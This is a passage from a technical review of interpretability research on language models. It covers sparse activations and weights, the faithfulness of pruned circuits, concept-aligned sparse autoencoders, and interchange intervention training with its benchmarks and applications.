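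They trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. With normalisation, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model of 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. At each of five sizes, members of the team then judged 60 units from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model, without knowing which model a unit came from. They spent one or two minutes on each unit, reading passages that activated it strongly. They counted a unit as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

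In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35 to about 60 percent. At 64 layers it rose only from 33 to 42 percent. The researchers don't know why, but units in larger models may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model, so the activation function may not account for the whole gain.

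To look for hidden features, one of the researchers chose a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. Unrelated passages were much more common among weak activations after normalisation than before. The test was informal and not blinded, but the result matches what the two-tier explanation predicts. Someone who monitors the unit before normalisation could miss features that later layers still receive.

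Elhage and colleagues later added that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. Strong activations show only whether a unit has one meaning when it is highly active, and SoLU specifically favours strong activations with a single meaning. The 60 percent figure is therefore closer to evidence that a unit's strong activations indicate a particular concept than to evidence that the unit responds only to that concept.

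Nobody chose the concepts that these units represent. One unit in a one-layer model responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Three units in a larger model responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Some concepts were also split across several units as models grew. A small model had one unit for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger model had separate units for particular hexadecimal characters.

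### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to zero, including those in the token embeddings. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

After each optimiser step, the method keeps the entries of each weight matrix with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix can keep two of its four entries and a step leaves them at 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, the method keeps 0.9 and −0.7. The optimiser still computes gradients for the other two, so either can return if a later step makes its absolute value larger than that of a kept entry. Training starts with all weights allowed to be nonzero and gradually lowers that share over the first half of the run, which made optimisation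 much easier.

The models also had mild activation sparsity, keeping only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in each layer. This helped to produce smaller circuits than the weight limit alone, but stronger activation sparsity gave a worse tradeoff between circuit size and performance.

The limit on nonzero weights gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which it usually lacks. Rotating the stream and the surrounding weights together would turn most of the zeros into small nonzero weights, which would exceed the limit.

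### A circuit that closes strings

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest part of a model that could do each one, which they call a circuit. Its nodes are single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

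Their pruning method gives every node a switch and trains the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node that stays on. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

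One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and relies on an attention head, which copies information between tokens. The head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token and copies a "value" from those that match best. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.
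2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The last token's query is constant, so the head finds the opening quote and copies its type.
3. A positive value makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative value makes a single quote more likely.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in the whole network, 9 of which belong to this circuit. When the researchers checked the circuit's nodes on all kinds of training text, only some had exactly one meaning.

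A second circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and adding unmatched brackets in a comment made it close a flat list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists.

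The explanation predicted new behaviour in the whole model, which is stronger evidence than the circuit's small size. But the bracket circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

### Circuit size, capability and cost

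Averaged over the tasks, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model with equal loss on the training text. The nodes were also necessary, since fixing them at their average values while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance.

With the total number of weights held constant, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Increasing the total while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the model better at predicting text. A wider model spreads the same number of connections across more units, so each unit has fewer of them.

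The improvement has a limit so far, because Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes this as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million total weights but set only 25 to 90 percent of them to zero, so even the sparsest models kept about 1 weight in 10, a much weaker constraint than 1 in 1,000.

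The larger obstacle is that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both in training and in use. Graphics processors multiply matrices in solid blocks, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up those blocks. On an H100, a widely used AI chip, the hardware for block multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the hardware that handles everything else. The researchers' software could be made more efficient, but they expect that weight-sparse networks will never match the efficiency of dense ones, and they don't propose training frontier models this way.

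They suggest two uses that avoid this problem. One is to build a series of interpretable models up to the capability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for patterns that recur in larger models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, whose probability of producing a single quote rose steeply. Changing another channel, which tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They picked both channels by hand. Bridges are a way to explain the dense model, but they leave its units as mixed as before rather than aligning them with concepts.

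### Whether the circuits match the model

A small circuit that performs a task might still work differently from the model it came from. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two language tasks, as did two of the three sparse models on a third task. The circuits also looked interpretable, but closer tests revealed four problems.

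First, pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. Drori required the model to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the right pronoun. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that served other purposes.

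Second, a circuit could omit an important step. The original model chose a pronoun using an attention head that attended back to the name. In the pruned version, the head attended equally to every token, but the model could still do the task because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names.

Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One was positive for male names in the original model and negative for female names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from statements only in the pruned model. Someone who labelled these nodes from the pruned circuit would have been wrong about what they represent in the original model.

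The last problem was that many pruned circuits failed on slightly different inputs. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences whose two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used this wrong rule. These circuits failed when both names had the same gender, although the original model was right 81 percent of the time on such sentences.

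One likely cause is layer normalisation. Removing nodes shrinks the activations, and the final normalisation enlarges what remains, so a few nodes that each contribute a little to the right answer can appear sufficient. When Drori held the normalisation at its original scale, circuits became much larger. They also generalised better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

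Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the nodes removed from a circuit with their averages, whereas Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. A commenter who referred to "our experiments" was surprised that zeros worked better, having generally seen the opposite, but found the evidence that nodes change their behaviour very clear. Another commenter had seen similar failures elsewhere, and explained that removing many nodes at once makes it possible to choose a set whose effects cancel out. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which discarded nodes to remove, so that a circuit passes only if it works under the worst choice.

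Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fell short of a stricter standard. Under that standard, an irrelevant node should be replaceable by any value it takes in training, and values with the same supposed meaning should be interchangeable. The bracket circuit has better support than the others because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model. Without such a test, a circuit's small size and readable nodes are weak evidence about how the model works. Drori's criticism concerns pruning, so it has little bearing on whether sparse training itself separates concepts.

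### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by removing one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model. They compared the model's predictions with and without the weight, then gave a language model the passages where the predictions changed most. The language model wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

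To test a guess, they removed the weight everywhere except where the program predicted it mattered, then did the reverse. For example, if removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and keeping it only at the predicted positions raises the loss by 0.0001, those positions recover 90 percent of the effect. If keeping it only at the other positions raises the loss by 0.0008, those recover 20 percent. The guess's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best guess scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all positions.

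The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. To pass in the strictest column, a weight needed a reliably high average over ten further samples of text. Drori's two models have the same architecture, and Pythia-70m is an ordinary small language model.

| Model | Text used to write the guess | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
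| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they differ mainly in sparsity. As the test became stricter, the dense model's rate fell almost to zero, but the gap between the models stayed at about 8 percentage points. The sparse model's advantage therefore doesn't come from guesses that merely fit one piece of text. The exact percentages are less certain, because changing the language model that wrote the guesses moved the rates by up to 30 points, although the ranking stayed the same.

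These results support sparse training but don't validate the pruned circuits. Most of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test, though some may have had roles that the programs couldn't express. The programs could use only nearby tokens, so they couldn't easily describe an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". One weight from the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the program could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could also use tokens up to eight positions back. The test shows when a weight matters but doesn't explain what it computes.

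A unit's weights can reveal a more complicated role than its activations suggest. In Drori's sparse model, one unit seemed to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its incoming weights raised its value for those verbs, while others lowered it for verbs of thought, such as "believed", or at commas and full stops. Someone who read only the unit's value would see the total of these influences and could not tell them apart.

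The poor results for dense models apply to single weights and don't show that those models' units are equally hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models described the models' features as sparsely as sparse autoencoders did.

### Assigning concepts to a sparse autoencoder

Sparsity alone can't place a chosen concept in a chosen unit, but adding labels can. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined sparsity and labels in a sparse autoencoder, the kind of separate network that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had used in *Towards Monosemanticity* to extract features from a one-layer transformer. Yang and Guo's team first trained GPT-2, a small language model, to answer questions about 1,000 invented people. They then froze its weights and trained the autoencoder on the activations of one layer.

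The questions concerned six kinds of fact: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Yang and colleagues reserved one entry of the autoencoder, called a slot, for each kind and left 10,000 entries free. If h is GPT-2's activation vector, ĥ its reconstruction and z the autoencoder's list of entries, the loss is

L = λ_rec |h − ĥ|² + λ_sp Σᵢ |zᵢ| + λ_align L_align + λ_⊥ L_⊥ + λ_val L_val

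The first two terms are those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and training starts with them alone. The other three enter in a second stage:

- L_align trains the slot for the right kind of fact to be the most active of the six.
- L_⊥ penalises correlation between the slots and the free entries, to discourage a second copy of the concept.
- L_val trains a small extra network to predict the answer itself from the slots.

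In GPT-2's layer 6, the right slot was the most active one on every ordinary test question and on 91.2 percent of questions with unfamiliar wording, compared with 16.7 percent expected by chance. At layer 0, it was the most active on only 23.8 percent of ordinary test questions, so the method depends on what the chosen layer already represents. A standard sparse autoencoder spread each kind of fact over hundreds or thousands of entries.

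Yang and colleagues then tested whether the slots could change GPT-2's answers. Each slot j has a direction vⱼ, which the autoencoder uses to rebuild h. During a question about one kind of fact, they added another slot's direction to GPT-2's activations:

h′ = h + αvⱼ

When they did this with the university slot during a question about someone's birth date, GPT-2 answered "Wesleyan University", the person's actual university. At α = 2, such swaps produced the correct new answer 84.7 percent of the time in the paper's detailed results, though its abstract gives 94.8 percent. The rate was 54 percent at α = 1 and 23 percent at α = 10. Many failures still gave the right type of answer, such as the wrong field of study for the majors slot.

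The correlation penalty was essential. Without it, the right slot was still the most active on 68.9 percent of questions with unfamiliar wording, but swaps succeeded only 4.6 percent of the time. A slot can therefore detect its concept fairly well but have almost no causal effect. Yang and colleagues attribute the low swap success rate to information about the concept leaking into the free entries.

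A harder task with 20 relations required GPT-2 to combine two facts, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The right slot was always the most active at both steps, and swaps worked about four times as often as with an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Swaps also worked better than steering with a linear probe, even though the probe identified the relation almost perfectly. All these tests used templated questions and short lists of concepts, which suit the method because each question has one clearly correct label.

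The alignment exists only in the autoencoder. A slot could learn to detect a concept that lies along a diagonal, like redness in the rotated street-object layer, but GPT-2's own units would stay mixed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match comes from their supervised training and may not reflect GPT-2's own structure. Setting a slot to zero has no effect on GPT-2 unless someone feeds the change back into its activations, and even then GPT-2 may still hold the same information somewhere the autoencoder doesn't capture. Aligning GPT-2's own units would require training its weights on the concept losses, and this method leaves those weights unchanged by design.

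## Training on swapped internal states

A unit can detect its concept without affecting the output, so *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes the causal effect the training target. Its method, interchange intervention training, changes the network's weights.

Suppose a stop-sign classifier has one block of units assigned to "red" and another to "eight-sided". The training procedure runs it on a red ball and on a blue octagon, then runs it on the octagon again with the "red" block set to the values it had for the ball. If each block encodes its assigned concept, the network now represents something red and eight-sided, and it should answer "stop sign". If it doesn't, training adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely.

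### From a causal model to a loss

The method starts with a causal model, here a short program with named intermediate variables. For example, a program that recognizes stop signs has one variable for whether the object is red and another for whether it has eight sides, and it outputs yes if both are true. The researcher assigns each variable to a fixed block of units in the network.

An interchange intervention is a run on one input, the base, in which some variables take the values they have on another input, the source. The researcher makes the same swap in the program and in the network, then compares the outputs. For a variable V and its block Π(V), the loss is

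Σ_{b,s} Loss(C(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s))

Here b is the base input and s is the source input. C(b; V ← s) is the program's output on b when V is set to the value it has on s, and N(b; Π(V) ← s) is the network's output on b when Π(V) is set to the value it has on s. Each variable adds its own sum to the loss, and training can also include the ordinary task loss.

The program computes the right answer for every swap, so nobody has to label the swapped runs. It needs the value of V for each source, which is the same information that a concept bottleneck gets from its labels. But a concept label specifies the value a unit should output, whereas the swap loss specifies only how the block must affect the final answer. The block can use any code for "red" that later layers can use, so a person may have to work out the code before reading the block.

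The gradient passes from the output of the swapped run back through the later layers as usual, then splits at the swapped layer. The part for the block continues into the source run, because the block's values came from there, and the rest continues into the base run. Both runs use the same earlier layers, so those layers' weights receive both gradients. The gradient through the source run trains them to put the variable's value into the block, and the gradient through the base run trains them to put everything else the answer needs outside it.

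Interchange intervention accuracy (swap accuracy) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the program's answer. If swap accuracy is 100 percent over all pairs of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the general theory of this relation. In its basic form, the theory sorts a detailed model's variables into blocks, matches each block to one variable of a simpler model, and requires interventions on the two models to have matching effects. The simpler model then leaves out detail but correctly describes how the network reaches its answers.

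A swap loss of zero guarantees this relation. No term in the sum can be negative, so if the total is zero, every term is zero and the network gives the program's answer after every swap. It also gives the program's answer on ordinary runs, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing.

The guarantee covers only the pairs in the sum, and only swaps of one variable at a time. One of the experiments below trained on about a million of the 250 billion ordered pairs that can be formed from its 500,000 training examples.

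### An AND network before and after one update

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both true. Call the first input "red" and the second "eight-sided", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network computes

- unit 1 = 0.45 × red + 0.05 × eight-sided
- unit 2 = 0.05 × red + 0.5 × eight-sided
- score = unit 1 + unit 2 − 1

and answers yes if the score is above 0. All four answers are correct:

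| Red | Eight-sided | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | No |

Another swap of unit 1 uses the third row as the base and the second as the source. The program takes "red" from the source and "eight-sided" from the base, so it outputs yes. The network takes 0.45 from the source and 0.50 from the base, so its score is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 and it outputs no.

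The network classified red octagons correctly only because each unit contains a trace of the other's concept. The two traces add 0.10 to the score, and the swap removes both. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, there are 32 swaps, of which 6 fail, so the swap accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25 percent. Two of the failed swaps remove both traces. The other four remove one trace and give a score of exactly 0, which isn't enough for a yes.

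A single training step on the failing swap repairs the network. It changes the weights as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1: weights on red, eight-sided | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.5012, 0.05 |
| Unit 2: weights on red, eight-sided | 0.05, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.5512 |
| Output weights on units 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 1.0231, 1.0256 |
| Output offset | −1 | −0.9488 |

The same swap now gives 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488 = 0.129, so the answer is yes. The other 31 swaps also give the right answer. The loss is still above zero because it also depends on how confident each answer is.

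The table shows which weights changed. Unit 1's value came from the source, which was red but not eight-sided, so only its weight on "red" changed. Unit 2's value came from the base, so only its weight on "eight-sided" changed. No weight in this network feeds both units, so none receives the double update.

The two weights of 0.05 remain after the update. Unit 1 is 0.50 for a red ball and 0.55 for a red octagon, so it fails the purity test even though swap accuracy is 100 percent. The update made the impurity too small to change an answer.

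### Digits that point to other digits

In the first of three larger experiments, each input was a square of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit was a pointer to the correct answer. A pointer of 0 to 3 selected the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left digit, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right digit. The training images never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. The test measured whether the network could handle these missing combinations of digit and position.

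The causal model identifies the four digits and then looks up the right one. Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer of an 18-layer image network into quadrants and assigned each digit to the quadrant above it. They also swapped between positions. For example, they could copy the quadrant for a 5 at the top right of one image into the bottom-left quadrant of another, even though no training image had a 5 at the bottom left. Such swaps make sense because all four digit variables have the same type.

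They compared this with two alternatives that use the same knowledge. One trained linear classifiers to read each digit from its block and let their errors change the network, much like supervised concept units. The other swapped quadrants of the images themselves and used the program to label the results. Every method was right on more than 99 percent of training images, but the missing combinations separated them:

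| Training | Correct answers | Swap accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Digit labels on the same units | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Swapped units | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Swapped units and digit labels | 96.01% | 96.64% |
| Swapped pieces of image | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Swapped units, same position only | 0.09% | 16.88% |

The last row suggests that most of the gain comes from exposure to new combinations. When a swap can only move a 5 from the bottom left of one image to the bottom left of another, it never creates a missing combination, and the network fails almost completely. Swapping pieces of images does create missing combinations and works nearly as well as swapping units, so swapping inside the network seems to add about 3 points.

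The chosen layer is also so early in the network that each quadrant still holds a filtered version of its own part of the image, with far more detail than the identity of a digit. Even with ordinary training, swap accuracy on the training combinations was 88.80 percent, which Geiger and colleagues attribute to convolution keeping information in place. Using blocks closer to the output did not work. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training can make a chosen block hold only a digit's identity.

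### Commands and sentences

In the navigation task, the blocks correspond more closely to concepts. The network takes as input a command, such as "walk to the small yellow cylinder", and a grid of objects, and outputs a sequence of moves. In the part of the network that processes the command, the researchers split 75 units into three blocks of 25, one each for the target's size, colour and shape. They split another 100 units, from which the network starts to produce its moves, into two blocks of 50, one each for the vertical and horizontal distance to the target.

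The table shows the percentage of fully correct sequences, averaged over three runs, in four kinds of situation that were missing from training. The last column is the swap accuracy of the network trained with both swaps and labels.

| Missing from training | Ordinary | Labels | Swaps | Both | Swap accuracy (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares | 56.0 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 80.4 | 70.7 |
| Small cylinders | 41.7 | 39.5 | 65.7 | 74.8 | 75.3 |
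| Targets to the south-west | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.7 | 11.8 |
| Sequences of 11 to 13 moves | 5.7 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 25.8 | 8.5 |

Swaps clearly helped with small cylinders, but with yellow squares, labels alone did about as well. Every method did poorly in the last two rows, although combining swaps and labels helped. A lack of examples may not fully explain these poor results, because a swap could in principle supply the missing directions by combining a southward distance from one example with a westward distance from another. The low swap accuracy suggests that the network had not learned a way of keeping the two distances in their blocks that generalized to new cases.

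The third task is to determine whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Its causal model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. For instance, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". Geiger and colleagues assigned this variable to units at the position of the first sentence's verb in BERT, a pretrained language model with 12 layers. They tried several layers, and from layer 6 onwards swap training brought both task accuracy and swap accuracy close to 100 percent.

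Here, unlike with the digits, training on recombined inputs gave perfect answers but very low swap accuracy. This is the clearest sign in the three experiments that swapping units during training changes how a network computes as well as what it answers. The other networks may still have stored the variable in units that the researchers hadn't assigned to it.

Geiger and colleagues found that the choice of block and the way they paired examples both substantially affected performance in the navigation task.

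### Work done by unassigned units

Swap training tests only the units that someone has assigned to a variable. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that the other units can still affect the answer even if every swap succeeds. They describe a program that computes 3x + 2 and a three-node network in which the researcher has assigned only one node to a variable.

This can go wrong when another node cancels the assigned node's value. Suppose the correct output is 3x + 2 and the model sums three nodes. The assigned node computes 3x, and the other two compute 3x + 2 and −3x. If x is 1, the nodes are 3, 5 and −3, and the output is 5, which is correct. Replacing the assigned node's value with 12, its value for x = 4, changes the output to 12 + 5 − 3 = 14, which is also correct because 3 × 4 + 2 = 14. Every swap of the assigned node gives the correct output, but in ordinary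 runs the 3x and −3x nodes cancel, and the unassigned 3x + 2 node supplies the whole answer.

Gupta and colleagues' strict variant also swaps unassigned nodes, and penalises any change in the answer:

Σ_{b,s} Loss(y_b, N(b; U ← s))

Here U is an unassigned node and y_b is the right answer for the base. In the example, the second node's value is 5 for the base and 14 for x = 4. Replacing the 5 with 14 gives 3 + 14 − 3 = 14, but the right answer is still 5, so the penalty is large. The simplest way to avoid this penalty during training is to make the unassigned nodes constant, so that only the assigned node depends on x.

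This formula swaps one unassigned node at a time, so it could miss two nodes that can each compensate for the other. It also does not penalise a node for storing a copy of x that later layers do not use. The strict variant therefore tests whether the concept has effects through other nodes, which is weaker than testing for completeness.

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained this way. It is for testing methods that search for circuits, since nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary models. For 85 of the transformers, the causal model was a program that the tool Tracr had compiled into transformer weights. Tracr's own transformers are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero. The strict method trains a new transformer to follow the same program, and the new transformer's weights look much more like those of an ordinary one. The method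 assigns each variable an entire attention head or MLP layer, not a single unit.

Both the plain and the strict method reached 100 percent swap accuracy on validation data for the 16 programs in the main evaluation. Swapping unassigned nodes still often changed the output with the plain method, but seldom did with the strict one.

When Gupta and colleagues replaced nodes with their averages, only the assigned nodes had an effect, but when they set nodes to zero, some unassigned ones did too. A node that always outputs 1 can add a constant to the answer, and the strict penalty allows this because swapping 1 for 1 changes nothing. They note that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable, but also that the circuits may not be entirely true. Some nodes outside the assigned blocks may therefore not be safe to delete.

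The training does not reliably work on new programs. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, applied the same procedure to 30 more programs, reloaded the trained transformers, and checked them on new inputs. In 21 cases the transformer did not reproduce its program's behaviour. One other program took too long to compile, which left 8. The failures may come from the training settings as much as from the method. They also found that one of the released InterpBench models was defective, and set aside 48 others because their circuits duplicated those of 8 models they kept.

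Training is slow for models this small. Most of the InterpBench models took 1 to 8 hours on one GPU. Training a similar model for *MIB* (2025), another interpretability benchmark, took 70 hours on an H100, though the model had only 6 layers and 64 units in its residual stream. Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. The collection has still been useful. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a test of AI agents built on 84 InterpBench circuits, with known roles for 163 components.

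### States that no input produces

In the AND network, the failing swap put the units at 0.45 and 0.50, a pair of values that none of the four inputs produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that this is nearly unavoidable. For example, if a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, a swap that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Every such swap stays inside the natural region only if that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

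In a box, every value of one unit can occur with every value of the others. Correlated concepts break this condition. If every red object in the data has eight sides, a swap that gives the network "red" without "eight-sided" puts it in a state it has never been in.

Grant and colleagues consider an unnatural state harmless if the later layers respond as they would to a natural one, for example because their weights cancel out the difference. They consider it harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. The output may then confirm the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason, or the swap may change some other behaviour that the test doesn't measure. Whether a state is harmful depends on the claim being tested, since one that doesn't affect the final answer could still mislead someone studying what an intermediate layer does.

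They studied swaps as a way to analyse trained models, which have not been trained on unnatural states. Swap training exposes the network to these states, which creates a new risk that it could learn to handle them differently from natural ones. In the 3x + 2 example, two nodes cancel in every natural state and stop cancelling only after a swap.

A possible remedy is an extra loss that keeps swapped states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, Grant and colleagues used one to bring swapped states closer to natural ones without changing swap accuracy. On synthetic tasks, a modified version made swaps work better on unfamiliar data. In these experiments, the researchers searched the networks for directions, so the results don't show how much the loss would help when the blocks are fixed in advance.

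### Fixing the units before the test

Researchers also use swap accuracy to look for a causal model in a network that nobody trained to follow one. They usually don't know which units to swap, so they learn a map from the layer's activations to new coordinates and swap those. Learning the map makes high swap accuracy much easier to get. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. With nonlinear maps, swap accuracy exceeded 80 percent even in networks with random weights.

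Requiring the map to be linear does not fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and add one neuron to it. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. Suppose we swap values along the diagonal between this neuron and the direction that makes a verb singular or plural. "Man" and "woman" differ in the neuron, so they also differ along the diagonal, and a swap between them changes the singular-plural direction too. With a suitable map, the model seems to choose "is" or "are" by gender, although gender plays no part in its choice. The researchers found similar false features in real models, for agreement and for adding two-digit numbers.

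An advantage of assigning concepts to fixed units is that if the gender neuron had been chosen beforehand and swapped alone, the swap would have had no effect, and the test would have given the right result. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers usually consider the fixed-unit definition too strict for ordinary networks, because concepts in those networks don't line up with neurons. Swap training avoids that objection by training the network to meet the definition. Fixing the units also removes the freedom to search for a misleading direction. But a high score is still not sufficient, since the 3x + 2 example uses fixed nodes and passes every swap.

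### Causal models that are wrong or unavailable

The swap loss trains the network towards whatever program the researcher supplies. If the program gives wrong answers, the task loss will conflict with it. But a program can also give right answers by the wrong steps. If every stop sign in the data is both eight-sided and lettered, a program that checks for "red" and "lettered" fits the data as well as one that checks for "red" and "eight-sided". Swap training could impose either program, and a researcher couldn't tell from high swap accuracy which one would work on real roads.

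*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises the approach because it requires a complete algorithm before anyone has studied the model. Nobody has such an algorithm for most of what a language model does. Even when researchers have a detailed hypothesis, an ordinary model may follow it only partly. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports swap accuracy for a published account of how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the correct one of two names, a well-studied task. Swapping the heads that output the name gave the predicted result 99.5 percent of the time, but swapping the heads for the intermediate step, which rules out the repeated name, did so only 64.5 percent of the time. A different kind of further training, which concentrates a behaviour in fewer components, raised the second figure to 93 percent.

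### Blood glucose and other applications

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) lists two earlier uses of swap training on language models. One group used swaps while training a smaller copy of BERT, which improved its language modelling and its results on standard benchmarks. Another group worked with models that process text as word fragments, and used swaps to teach them about the characters in each fragment. *CAuSE* (2025) uses swaps to train a network that explains a classifier of combined images and text, so that the network matches the classifier's internal steps as well as its answers.

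Esponera and Cinà used the method to predict blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. An existing simulator, which the US drug regulator has accepted as a substitute for some preclinical trials, provides a causal model for this. It tracks 13 quantities, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver. The network had one module for each quantity, with connections that followed the simulator's.

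Esponera and Cinà removed the terms that caused feedback loops in the simulator because the network's one-way structure could not represent them. With this simplified simulator as the causal model, swap training gave lower average errors than the other method at all four times and more consistent results across ten runs. But the ranges of the two methods overlapped, and the sample was too small for a significance test. All the patients were simulated, 200 for training and validation and 30 for testing.

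The simplification made the causal model less accurate, because the feedback between glucose and insulin matters in real patients. With the full simulator, none of the four network designs improved on every measure at every time.

The swap loss did show which parts of the mechanism the network had learned least well. It was highest for the modules that represent glucose in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin, where the simulator's equations are the most complicated or depend on the most complicated ones. This is a practical benefit of giving each variable its own block, since a single error figure for the whole network would not show where it departs from the simulator.

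The network predicted less accurately than published models. Its best version with the full simulator had a typical error of about 37 mg/dL at 60 minutes, compared with about 23 and 22 for two earlier models that also used medical knowledge. Those two were tested more narrowly, one on ten simulated patients and the other on a single patient.

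## Reserving places for a few concepts

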